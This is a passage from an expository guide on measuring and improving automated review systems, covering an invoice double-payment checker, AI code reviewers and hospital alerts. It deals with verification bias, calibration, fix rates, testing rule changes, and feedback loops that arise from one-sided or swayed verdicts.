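The estimate is rough because it depends on only six cases. Finding 6 in 300 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.9% and 4.3%, or roughly 80 to 390 missed payments. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Even if the auditor had found none, the system could still have missed about 90 payments. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true rate after zero cases in *n* checks is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1% here.

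Checking more invoices would narrow the range, but every hundred would take 5 hours if each invoice takes three minutes. If the system scores every invoice, the auditor can use her time better by checking more of those just below the threshold. She then has to weight the groups as in the audit of the findings.

Testing the system on problems that people already know about takes less work. Trębacz and colleagues did this with issues that an earlier version of OpenAI's reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. They acknowledge that such a test can't show whether new issues the reviewer raises are correct. It also leaves out bugs that both the earlier version and the people missed, so it is more useful for comparing versions than for estimating recall.

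### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long studied what happens when a test result decides who gets checked. For example, doctors may test a man's blood for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) but recommend a biopsy only if the level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that little is then known about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Estimating the test's accuracy only from the men who had a biopsy leads to an error called *verification bias*.

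The same error is easy to make with the auditor's figures, because she checked 200 of the 1,000 flagged invoices but only 300 of the 9,000 others.

| Invoices | Double payments | No double payment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, in the sample | 125 | 75 |
| Not flagged, in the sample | 6 | 294 |
| Flagged, estimate for the quarter | 714 | 286 |
| Not flagged, estimate for the quarter | 180 | 8,820 |

Pooling the 500 checked invoices would give a recall of 125 ÷ 131, or 95%, instead of 80%. This gives missed payments too little weight, because the auditor checked one in five flagged invoices but only one in thirty of the others. If she had checked only flagged invoices, the calculated recall would have been 100%, however many payments the system missed.

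The same pooling makes the system look more likely to flag correct payments than it is. In the sample, it left 294 of 369 correctly paid invoices unflagged (80%), but the estimate for the quarter is 8,820 of 9,106 (97%). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pair of errors in medicine. When only patients with positive results get the definitive test, researchers overestimate sensitivity (recall) and underestimate specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative).

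Weighting the two groups by their real size is a simple form of a correction that the statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed. According to *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, their method uses the proportions of sick and healthy people among those who had the definitive test to estimate the numbers among those who didn't. In the example, it applies the 2% from the 300 checked invoices to the other 8,700.

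The correction works only if the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats the unchecked cases as missing data and distinguishes methods by why the data is missing. In the simpler case, the decision to check depends only on the test result and other recorded facts. If clerks check unflagged invoices whenever a supplier sounds annoyed, without recording the annoyance, the invoices they check will contain more double payments than the rest. Random selection avoids this, and *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19* (2021) suggests it for studies that can't give every patient the definitive test.

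A correction also can't make up for too few cases. The simulation study that discusses PSA found the statistical methods inadequate when there are few false negatives (sick people the test missed). If the auditor had happened to find 3 double payments instead of 6, the estimated recall would have been 89%, and with 9 it would have been 73%.

Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals had this bias. A software company that publishes a recall figure should therefore say how many cases without findings it checked and how it chose them.

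### Checking the stated probabilities

The system's probabilities help the owner only if they are accurate. A system is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the findings it marks 0.9 are true.

Suppose the auditor checks 40 findings that the system marked 0.9, and 28 (70%) are true. With 40 cases, the true rate is probably between 55% and 82%. That whole range is below 90%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation and the system is overconfident.

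The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced to assess weather forecasts, measures such errors in a single number. For each finding, subtract the stated probability from the outcome (1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was not), then square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. For the 40 findings, it is

[28 × (1 − 0.9)² + 12 × (0 − 0.9)²] ÷ 40 = (0.28 + 9.72) ÷ 40 = 0.25.

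If the system had marked them all 0.7, the score would have been

[28 × (1 − 0.7)² + 12 × (0 − 0.7)²] ÷ 40 = (2.52 + 5.88) ÷ 40 = 0.21.

The difference of 0.04 is the penalty for overconfidence, and it equals the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. A system that marked every finding 0.5 would also score 0.25, so marking these findings 0.9 was no better than marking them all 0.5.

Calibration alone doesn't make probabilities useful. If the system marked all 40 findings 0.7 and 28 were true, it would be calibrated, but the head of accounts still wouldn't know which to check first. Suppose it instead marked 20 of them 0.95, of which 19 were true, and the other 20 0.45, of which 9 were true. These probabilities are calibrated too, and they separate the strong findings from the weak ones. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15.

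The outcomes should come from the audit, because an owner who sees "0.9" on the screen may confirm a finding for that reason. The system would then look well calibrated partly because she trusted it. The firm should also calculate a separate score for each kind of finding, because a system that is overconfident about rent and underconfident about deliveries can look calibrated when the two are combined.

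### What a fix rate leaves out

Companies that can't afford audits often judge a rule by its fix rate, the share of its warnings that developers act on. Luo and colleagues, who mostly work at Amazon Web Services, argue that this misjudges the rule's long-term value. Their tool, CodeGuru Reviewer, comments on code changes inside Amazon. They count a warning as fixed if it is gone when the developer merges the change.

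A fix rate can mislead for two reasons. First, it favours rules whose warnings are easy to act on. Developers can quickly remove a password from their code, but replacing a weak encryption method may take months because other programs rely on it. A developer who leaves the old method in place may still choose a better one for the next project. Second, developers who learn from a warning stop triggering it. They then drop out of the fix rate, which increasingly reflects the developers who disagree with the rule.

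To detect learning, Luo and colleagues counted what they call true negatives, which are code changes that use the commands a rule covers without triggering it. They followed developers for up to 12 months after their first warning from one of five rules. For the rule against opening files and never closing them, 142 of the 246 developers warned (58%) fixed the problem. Later, 62 of the 246 wrote the same kind of code again, and 48 of them (77%) got it right without a warning. Only 4 of the other 14 (29%) fixed the problem, so the fix rate halved even though most of the returning developers no longer needed the warning.

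After a few warnings, the fix rates of all five rules settled at around 20%, so they no longer distinguished good rules from bad ones. Luo and colleagues then looked at developers with at least three relevant code changes, and counted those who neither wrote correct code nor fixed the warnings more than half the time. These developers made up 19% of the total for the file rule and 81% for a rule about checking who owns a storage location. Written feedback did not reflect some of these differences, since two rules about handling failed operations received almost identical feedback but had shares of 28% and 46%.

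These results are suggestive at best. There was no comparison group without warnings, and some developers may have already known the rule and broken it once by mistake. Only a quarter of the developers in the file example wrote relevant code again, and Luo and colleagues say that they did not intend any of their results to be statistically significant. A true negative means only that the code satisfied the rule, and the rule may be wrong.

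The argument applies to precision too. Suppose the accounts clerks learn from the findings and start checking for duplicates before they pay. The next quarter, the system correctly reports 200 double payments instead of 714, while the number of false findings stays at 286. Its precision falls from 71% to 41%, although the matching rule hasn't changed. An analyst who looked only at that figure might switch the rule off. An audit of both flagged and unflagged invoices would be a better measure. If the missed payments fell in the same proportion, the estimated total would drop from 894 double payments per 10,000 invoices to about 250.

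## Turning corrections into changes

The auditor estimated that 286 of the quarter's 1,000 findings were untrue, but the analyst who maintains the system can't tell from that number what to repair. She has to group the corrections by cause and choose the smallest change that addresses each cause. She then tests the change and ships it, reverts it if it does harm, or declines it. Many teams don't do this. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 25% of 1,203 respondents said they refined AI review using human feedback, and 11% said they scaled it back after negative feedback from developers.

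### Finding the cause

Suppose the analyst reads the auditor's notes on the 75 untrue findings in the sample. Of these, 30 concern rent and other fixed monthly charges, 20 concern separate deliveries that cost the same, 15 come from mistyped invoice numbers, and 10 have other causes. A rule about recurring charges would address the rent findings. Addressing the mistyped numbers requires a check when the clerk enters an invoice, which happens outside the system. The analyst has to weight the counts as in the audit before deciding which cause is the largest.

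The number of complaints is a poor guide to where the faults are. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) examined the 120 warning rules at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, that had drawn at least ten written comments from clinicians overriding an alert. Of these rules, 62 had produced at least one alert that contradicted the rule's stated logic, and another 13 ignored an important fact in a patient's record.

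Aaron and colleagues then tested whether a simple ranking would have found these 75 faulty rules. Among the 20 rules with the most comments per alert, only 8 were faulty, while a random choice of 20 would have included about 12. Ranking the rules by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and using a trained text classifier put 17 there. The researchers built the list of angry words from the same comments, so it may work less well elsewhere.

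The comments also helped explain what was wrong. One alert warned of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, and clinicians objected that the level was normal. The alert appeared whenever the potassium field contained text, such as a note about a damaged blood sample, instead of a number. After the maintainers fixed this, the alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug list put it in a separate class. The hospital group now sends the maintainers a daily email with every override comment.

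Similar faults recur across hospitals. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) list changes to medical codes, software upgrades, transfers between computer systems, and poor initial design as causes. A maintainer can therefore save time by checking for recent changes before rewriting a rule.

Sometimes the change happened outside the software. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a team at the Mayo Clinic screened about 1,500 kinds of alerts and found that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had been steady for months, and an expert panel attributed four of those eight to regulatory requirements, so a maintainer can't simply switch them off. But an alert about missing isolation precautions for infected patients rose sharply in April 2023, and technical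 staff found no error in its logic.

The rise came around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The alert also interrupted bedside nurses, who regarded infection surveillance as somebody else's job. The team recommended showing the alert silently and only to infection-control administrators. The team didn't measure the long-term effect of its approach.

Jiang and colleagues trace each bad answer from their support assistant, which looks things up in documents, to missing documentation, a failed search, unsuitable instructions, a mistake by the model or a broken tool. Each cause has a team that can repair it. To distinguish missing documentation from a failed search, they check whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and whether the answer existed anywhere in the documentation. In one set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were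 already in the documentation, so writing new pages for them would have been wasted effort.

They also group repeated questions, since 33 separate sessions opened with the same question. An accounts analyst should likewise treat 12 dismissals about the same rental contract as one problem.

### What can be changed

The analyst can choose among six kinds of change. The times in the table are rough estimates for a small firm.

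| Change | Invoice example | Speed | Reach | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Explain why two delivery notes don't rule out a double payment | Hours | Everyone who reads that kind of finding | Restore the old text |
| Rule or threshold | Ignore equal monthly payments under a rental contract | Hours or days | Every invoice the rule covers | Restore the old rule and recheck the invoices it skipped |
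| Stored note | "Supplier X bills each order in two halves" | Minutes | Cases where the software retrieves the note | Delete the note and recheck the findings that used it |
| Instruction to a language model | "Open the contract before reporting a repeated charge" | Minutes to write, days to test | Possibly every finding | Restore the old instruction |
| Source document | Add the missing rental contracts | Days | Every finding that depends on the document | Remove it and update the search index |
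| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Retrain the model on past verdicts | Weeks | Possibly every finding, including unrelated ones | Go back to the old model, which also loses the useful lessons |

The smallest change is the one that affects the fewest other findings, and it may not be the quickest to make. An instruction takes a minute to write but can change how the system assesses every invoice. A stored note about one supplier affects far fewer findings, provided the software retrieves it only for that supplier.

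Retraining on owners' verdicts affects the widest range of future findings, and a mistaken verdict is hard to remove afterwards. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes an attempt to filter feedback before training. A language model grades each developer's feedback on an AI code review from 0 to 5 and rewrites it as a one-sentence critique, which helps train an AI judge. Feedback scores well if it identifies a specific problem in the review, which keeps out bare complaints but can let through feedback that is specific and wrong.

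### Google's Tricorder

Google had an effective way of turning complaints into repairs years before AI reviewers became common. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes how it worked in Tricorder, Google's platform for automatic code checks. Every warning had a "Not useful" button, and each click filed a bug report with the team that owned the check. The Tricorder team also compared these clicks with those on "Please fix", the button reviewers used to ask for a repair. If the ratio for a check rose above 10%, the team switched the check off until its owners improved it.

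Owners who ignored complaints indefinitely would therefore lose their check. The Tricorder team rarely had to disable a check permanently, but several times it disabled one temporarily while the owners removed or revised its noisiest parts.

The 10% limit was chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers and matched limits at other companies. A firm that copies it should also set a minimum number of clicks. If 5% of the clicks on a check are negative in the long run, a batch of 20 will include three or more negative ones, enough to exceed the limit, about 8% of the time. A firm with hundreds of checks would regularly switch off good ones by chance.

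A complaint also doesn't show which part of a check needs fixing. For example, every time developers complained about Google's check on text-formatting calls, the check was right. Loosening the rule would have hidden real faults, so the team fixed the check's message instead.

Google also learned to limit who could customise the checks. An earlier tool, FindBugs, let each developer filter the warnings, so colleagues on the same project saw different results and could not be sure that everyone had seen a given problem. Tricorder allowed settings only for whole projects. By January 2018, it offered about 70 optional analyses, and 2,500 projects had enabled at least one. In an accounts department, a setting that hides rent findings should likewise apply to everyone who handles those suppliers.

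### How AI reviewers use corrections

Google's later AI reviewer, AutoCommenter, checks code against the company's written guidelines. According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), the tool's maintainers used feedback to adjust the training data and thresholds, and to suppress comments based on particular guideline pages. Developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of its comments in code review, so the team also estimated the share that developers resolved, which was about 40%.

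BitsAI-CR, another AI code reviewer, relies even more on what developers do. Its maintainers measure how often developers later change the lines it flags, and remove rules whose comments are usually correct but rarely lead to a change (*BitsAI-CR*, 2025). This makes sense for trivial points of style but is riskier for security, because a slow repair, such as replacing weak encryption, would count against the rule.

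Several newer tools turn corrections into written instructions. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* (2026), the company's AI code reviewer, Bugbot, turns downvotes, developers' replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules. It activates the rules that gather enough support and disables those that stop being useful. The human reviewers' comments are especially valuable because they can reveal bugs that Bugbot missed.

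Cursor says that more than 110,000 code projects have enabled this feature and that it has generated more than 44,000 rules. That is less than one rule for every two projects, and neither figure measures whether the reviews improved. Cursor announced its highest resolution rate to date in the same release, but Alenezi showed that a comment can be resolved without the fault being repaired.

Teams that use automatic rules also need a way to undo bad ones. In a forum post titled *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a Cursor customer asked for human approval before a learned rule takes effect, a version history, and a link from each rule to the feedback behind it. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) provides a template that would help, in which each rule has an identifier, scope, reason, date and the review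 comment that prompted it. People add a rule only when a comment points to a type of mistake that could recur, so a one-off typing error doesn't become a permanent instruction.

As rules accumulate, a reviewer may have to read hundreds of them to check a small change. Kleene, an AI reviewer at GA technologies, avoids this by giving the model a short description of when each rule applies. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) explains that the model then opens only the rules it considers relevant. Kleene also records the findings it withdraws. An analyst could search that record for true findings that a new rule wrongly eliminated.

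OpenAI's Codex Security scanner stores much of what it learns in a *threat model*, a short description of how a project works and where it is vulnerable. The scanner drafts the threat model from the code, and users can edit it. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends listing the places where outside data enters, the parts of the software that trust each other, the sensitive data, and the areas to review first. If the findings seem off, OpenAI recommends editing the threat model first.

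When a user changes the severity of a finding, the scanner can use the correction to refine the threat model for later scans. For example, a team might lower the severity of a flaw because only employees can reach that part of the software. If the threat model then describes the area as internal, the scanner may rate other flaws there lower too. If the company later opens the area to customers, somebody has to correct the description, which is easier than correcting model weights because people can read the text.

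OpenAI reports that during the scanner's trial period, false positives fell by more than 50% and findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. The company also improved the way users supply information about their projects during the trial, so these figures don't isolate the effect of feedback. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to run the same version of the scanner on similar projects with and without users' corrections.

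### Testing changes against fixed answers

Jiang and colleagues ran more careful tests, though mainly on the program that diagnoses their assistant's bad answers rather than on the assistant itself. Three scientists labelled the correct diagnosis for 150 turns (a user's question and the assistant's answer), and a fourth settled disagreements. The team then froze the labels so that they could test every proposed change against the same set. About two thirds of the turns had a label from only one scientist, so some labels may be wrong.

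The team used 98 turns to develop changes and held out the other 52. It kept turns from the same conversation in the same set, because otherwise a change tailored to one turn could appear to work on a held-out turn that was closely related. Before each trial, a reviewer named target cases that should improve and control cases that should stay the same.

The team ran 16 trials. Four were for reference, including one with no change and one with a change that should have had no effect. Of the 12 proposed improvements, the team accepted 3 and rejected 9. Agreement with the experts rose as follows:

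| Version of the diagnostic program | 98 development turns | 52 held-out turns | All 150 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| AI judge may overrule certain rules | 80 | 37 | 117 |
| Better tests of whether the assistant had enough information and should have asked a question | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules about clarifying questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

Most of the rejected changes tried to make the AI judge reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. The accepted ones changed how the program interpreted or combined the evidence. Similarly, an accounts analyst might gain little by telling a model to "be more careful about rent" and more by having it compare the payment dates with the contract.

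The held-out result is encouraging but weak. Agreement rose from 67% to 77%, a difference of only five turns. Even if no turn got worse, a change with no real effect would move all five in the same direction about 6% of the time.

### Null edits and regression to the mean

A null edit changes the text of an instruction but not its meaning, so it shows how much the results vary without any important change. Jiang and colleagues made such an edit and ran the program twice on 171 turns, some of which had no expert label. The diagnosis changed for 9 turns in one run and 11 in the other. The edit made the program request new answers from the language model instead of reusing stored ones, and the new answers sometimes differed. Only two turns changed both times, so the team couldn't solve the problem by removing a few unstable cases.

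This matters for the small gains in the table, such as the last two accepted changes, which each improved the total by 3 turns. If 9 or 11 diagnoses change at random, and each change is as likely to fix an error as to create one, a net gain of 3 or more occurs about a quarter of the time. The team therefore required the target cases to improve while the control cases stayed stable. The nine-turn gain from letting the judge overrule certain rules is more reliable, because that trial reused the judge's stored answers, which removed this randomness.

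A null edit also protects against *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to look more ordinary when measured again. Suppose a language model checks 1,000 test invoices. It always gets 60 wrong and gets another 80 wrong half the time, so each run produces about 100 errors. An analyst collects the 100 invoices it got wrong in one run and reruns the unchanged system on them. It gets the same 60 wrong but only about 20 of the other 40, for a total of 80 errors. If a new instruction reduces the errors on these invoices to 70, it has prevented only about 10, because about 20 would have disappeared without it.

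Jiang and colleagues applied this reasoning when they tried to fix the assistant, which often asked users for more details when it already had enough information to answer. They tested a new instruction on 288 questions with two language models and compared it with a fresh run of the old instruction.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the assistant asked a clarifying question 145 times in the original run, 128 times in the repeat and 101 times with the new instruction. Measured against the original run, the new instruction would appear to have prevented 44 questions instead of 27. With GPT-5.6, the number fell from 68 in the repeat to 37 with the new instruction.

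As a side effect of the repair, the assistant more often failed to ask for information it needed, in 9 cases instead of 4 with Claude and 24 instead of 17 with GPT-5.6. A test that counted only unnecessary questions would have missed this. The control cases also changed, so Jiang and colleagues can't tell whether the content of the instruction mattered or whether any edit of that kind would have had a similar effect. They recommend adding a placebo instruction to future tests.

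In another experiment, they wrote a missing page about AI coding assistants and inserted it directly into the material the model read. The share of expected facts that the model used rose from 7.0% to 20.2%, compared with 6.0% when they inserted an unrelated page of the same length. The 20.2% is an upper limit, because in normal use the assistant would first have to find the page. Each documentation change needs human approval before it reaches the live system, and none had yet been approved.

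### Shipping, reverting or declining

The Clickbusters programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center shows that a review can sensibly leave an alert unchanged. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24 volunteers, many of them clinicians, reviewed 84 alerts in 2020. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and switched off 10.

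For each alert, the volunteers examined its logic, its history, the medical evidence and the comments of people who overrode it. The programme advised making one or a few changes at a time, testing them before release and keeping the old version in case someone needed to restore it. If an analyst releases five changes together and the results get worse, she won't know which one to undo.

McCoy and colleagues estimate that the programme removed about 71,000 alerts a week, or 15% of the total. A single unnecessary alert about chronic care accounted for 40,813 of them. The reduction is weak evidence that patients benefited, because a hospital could also reduce alerts by switching off a useful warning. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also monitoring response times, the reasons for overrides and later effects on safety.

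The programme also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected how often alerts appeared. McCoy and colleagues used the unmodified alerts to correct for this. For a 20% fall in those alerts, they attributed 80% of the fall in the modified alerts to the programme. That works for an alert switched off completely, but it overstates the programme's effect on one that still appears. If a modified alert fell from 1,000 to 600 a week, for example, this method would attribute 320 of the 400 to the programme. But the general 20% decline alone would have reduced the alert to 800, so the change removed only 200. More than half of the reported total came from one switched-off alert, which limits the error.

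The accounts analyst can now test two rules for the rent findings. Her targets are 40 rent findings that the auditor judged untrue. Her controls are 10 real double payments of rent and 50 findings unrelated to rent. When she reruns the unchanged system, 2 of the 40 untrue findings disappear.

| Proposed rule | Untrue rent findings removed | Real double payments hidden | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
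| Ignore all rent payments | 38 of 40 | 6 of 10 | Decline |
| Ignore equal payments for different months if the contract lists a monthly charge | 33 of 40 | 0 of 10 | Ship to a few suppliers first |

The narrower rule removes about 31 untrue findings, not counting the two that disappeared anyway. If the 50 unrelated findings stay the same, she can release the rule. But ten real cases are too few to prove it safe, because a rule that hides a quarter of real double payments would still have about a 6% chance of hiding none of these ten. So she keeps the hidden findings in the log and has the auditor check a random sample each month. If the sample contains a real double payment, she restores the old rule and rechecks every invoice that the new one skipped.

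## What the loop does to the system over time

An analyst who hides some rent findings this quarter also changes next quarter's finding log, because the head of accounts can't answer findings she never sees. After a few years, the system may depend on thousands of verdicts and dozens of changes, and each change will have affected the evidence for the next one. Some of these effects are useful, but others make the system worse while its figures improve.

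### Fewer repeated errors

The loop should stop the system from repeating its mistakes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, give some evidence that it can. They trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. They trained one model on the first two years and never updated it, and retrained another every year on all the earlier data, with the correct outcomes. Over the whole period, the retrained model ranked patients by risk much better.

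Dismissals are useful evidence. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) simulates a program that receives feedback only on whether each of its answers was right. The study found that learning from both failures and successes works better than learning from successes alone, but doesn't replace full labels. A model trained on 3,342 successes scored 0.905, while one trained on 1,800 fully labelled examples scored 0.924. The successes were cases the program could already answer, which probably made them less informative. A correction such as "it was the third invoice" is therefore more useful than a bare dismissal, which rules out one answer without supplying the right one.

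The analyst can check whether the loop is working by counting the false findings whose cause has supposedly been fixed. If independent checks suggest there were 100 false rent findings in one quarter and 20 in the next, with a similar number of rent payments and no real duplicates hidden, the new rule is probably working. A fall in dismissals isn't enough evidence, because the system may be reporting fewer findings overall.

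### Suppression that cannot correct itself

Suppose the software mutes a kind of finding after the owner dismisses five in a row, and findings of this kind are right 3 times in 10. Even an owner who never makes a mistake will dismiss the first five with probability

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

If the system has 20 such kinds, it will mute three or four of them on their first five findings. If the rule applies to any five dismissals in a row, it will eventually mute all 20, after an average of 16 or 17 findings each. It will also eventually mute a kind that is right 7 times in 10, after about 590 findings on average.

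Muting these findings may cost the firm money. In the earlier example, checking a finding costs 2 euros and a false alarm costs another 5. At those costs, if findings about 50-euro payments are right 3 times in 10, each is worth an average of 0.3 × 50 − 2 − 0.7 × 5 = 9.50 euros.

Once the software mutes a kind of finding, the owner gives no more verdicts on it, so if that kind was useful, the log will contain no evidence that muting it was a mistake. The analyst can see in the log when the software keeps showing a useless kind, because the owner continues to dismiss it.

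Precision may even improve when the software mutes true findings. Suppose it mutes 200 of the quarter's 1,000 findings, and 60 of those 200 are true. Precision rises from 71% to 82%, because 654 of the remaining 800 findings are true. Recall falls from 80% to 73%, but the firm sees that only if somebody checks invoices the system didn't flag.

A longer trial reduces the chance of muting a useful kind of finding by mistake. With the costs above, a finding about a 50-euro payment is worth showing if it is right more than about 13% of the time. The analyst could therefore mute a kind only if the owner confirms no more than 3 of its first 30 findings. For a kind that is right 3 times in 10, this rule reduces the chance of muting it from 17% to about 1%. Every mute should have an end date, because a kind that was useless last year may become useful when the firm changes suppliers.

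### Learning from one-sided feedback

Computer scientists call this problem *apple tasting*. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long) introduced a model in which a program accepts or rejects items one at a time and gets feedback only on those it accepts. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) explains the name with a person who must taste or discard each apple, and who loses by tasting a rotten one or discarding a good one. The person learns nothing about the apples they discard. Spam filters have the same problem, since people rarely check their spam folders.

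How much this matters depends on what the program has to learn. Suppose exactly one supplier on an endless list double-bills. A program that flags nobody will never learn which one. If instead every supplier but one double-bills, the program can flag them all and learn the exception from a single dismissal. Raman and colleagues show that the number of unavoidable mistakes grows with the square root of the number of cases in the first kind of problem, but is at most one in the second.

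They also quote a general result from later work by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. Take a program that would make at most *M₊* false alarms and *M₋* misses if it learned the truth about every case. With feedback only on the cases it flags, a randomised version can keep its expected mistakes over *T* cases to at most

*M₊* + 2√(*T* × *M₋*).

With 20 false alarms and 4 misses, the limit is 420 mistakes in 10,000 invoices (4.2%) and 4,020 in a million (0.4%). One-sided feedback can therefore cause many mistakes at first, but a program can overcome this if it keeps flagging some cases it would otherwise ignore. The formula assumes that some available rule gets every case right and that the owner never errs. When the answers contain errors, Raman and colleagues still find that the extra mistakes, compared with the best available rule, grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

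A model that retrains only on the cases it flagged can fail completely, even when it has no effect on how people behave. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example that can be read as being about loans. There are two groups of applicants, and everyone in both would repay. The lender's model accepts only the smaller group, which is 10% of the applicants, so the lender sees only their repayments. The model is less flexible than real ones, and raising its estimate for one group lowers its estimate for the other. Each repayment therefore pushes the model further toward predicting that the other 90% would default, until it reaches the most extreme setting it allows.

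To handle missing answers, Valdrighi and colleagues treat each one as a range of possibilities and train the model for the worst case within that range. In their simulated lending experiments, this performed almost as well as having all the answers. The method still requires reasonable limits on what the missing answers could be, and new answers help narrow them.

### Showing a small random share

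The simplest way to get new answers is to keep showing the owner a few of the findings that the software would otherwise hide. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for AI agents in which one component scores possible actions and decides which ones the agent carries out. If an action scores below the threshold, it isn't carried out, so nobody sees the outcome and the score may never change. The remedy is to try some of the rejected actions, at a rate that doesn't depend on their scores. Adding randomness only among actions above the threshold wouldn't help, because those below it would still never be selected.

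Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, tested random selection on simulated insurance claims. Two characteristics of a claim made fraud more likely, and the insurer had to learn how much each one mattered. An insurer that always investigated the most suspicious claim kept choosing claims with the highest values on both characteristics. It learned their combined effect but could not tell how much each contributed, and after 1,000 investigations its estimates had settled on the wrong values. An insurer that chose claims at random, with a higher chance of picking more suspicious ones, learned the right values.

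Random selection can still neglect unlikely cases. Revelas and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing learning against immediate results. It soon learned which claims had a high risk of fraud but learned the low risks poorly, because it rarely selected low-risk claims for investigation. Sampling every muted kind of finding at a minimum rate avoids this.

*From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) reports a similar test with AI agents. Predictions of which tool calls would be useful improved on average when the researchers revealed the results of a larger share of the calls the system would have skipped. The findings varied too much to distinguish neighbouring rates, and the comparison left out the cost of the extra calls, so a firm can't use it to choose a rate.

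For the invoice system, suppose a muted kind of finding would come up 40 times a quarter. Showing 10% of these gives the head of accounts 16 findings a year, which take her 48 minutes. If 3 in 10 are true, she will probably see about five true ones, and the chance that she sees none is below 1%. The log should mark these findings as a random sample so that the analyst can estimate precision from them. A random sample is easy to analyse, and nobody can predict which findings will be in it, but randomness isn't necessary for learning. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proved that a program without it can also learn from one-sided feedback.

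Adam and colleagues object that doctors would not accept random decisions, because two similar patients might get different predictions. The objection is weaker for muted findings, because the random sample only adds checks. A hospital could also send the muted alerts to a reviewer instead of interrupting the doctor.

### Learning from swayed verdicts

More verdicts don't help much if the owner tends to agree with whatever she sees, as some reviewers in the product-ad study may have done. Suppose owners confirm 90% of true findings and 60% of untrue ones. If *p* is the precision, the confirmation rate is

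0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.3*p*.

| Precision | Confirmation rate | Share of confirmed findings that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 78% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 30% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 63% | 14% |

If precision falls from 50% to 30%, the confirmation rate falls only from 75% to 69%. With 400 verdicts a quarter, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time, so an analyst could easily dismiss it as noise. An independent check of 100 randomly chosen findings a quarter would show the 20-point fall much more clearly.

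The firm could use planted cases to estimate the 90% and 60%, then calculate the precision from the confirmation rate. But a 3-point error in the confirmation rate becomes a 10-point error in the precision, and the two percentages may change over time.

Retraining on these verdicts can also reinforce errors. If the firm treats every confirmed finding as true, 40% of the examples it labels true are false when precision is 50%, and 61% are false when precision is 30%. A model trained on these false examples may repeat the mistakes, and the owner may then confirm them again.

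### Retraining on data the model influenced

In Adam and colleagues' hospital simulation, a third model was retrained every year on data that its own mistakes had changed. Whenever it wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the researchers recorded a death, to represent a doctor who trusts the prediction and gives palliative care instead of treatment. The third model did worse than the model that was never retrained, so whether retraining helped depended on the quality of the recorded outcomes.

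In a related test, the model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it predicted death for 20% of the patients who would survive. This rate rose steadily over 50 updates, but a common performance measure, the AUC, stayed flat and so didn't reveal the damage. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. It stayed flat because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, even though more survivors now scored above the cut-off for predicting death.

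Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, extended this to data about income and credit. They warn that a model can end up predicting its own past outputs while its performance on the recorded outcomes seems stable or even improves. A silent trial, in which the model runs but nobody sees its predictions, can't detect the problem because the predictions can't yet influence the recorded outcomes. In the earlier study, the team suggested watching for a jump in the model's apparent recall after people start using it, since this may mean that the predictions are influencing the recorded outcomes rather than that the model has improved.

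Most of these simulations assume the worst case, where every false alarm is recorded as fact, but the owners in the last example confirm only 60% of untrue findings. When the 2020 study simulated doctors who followed the model only some of the time, the model's false positive rate rose more slowly. Another difference is that a wrong verdict doesn't change how many times the firm paid, so the firm can still use a supplier's statement to correct the log later.

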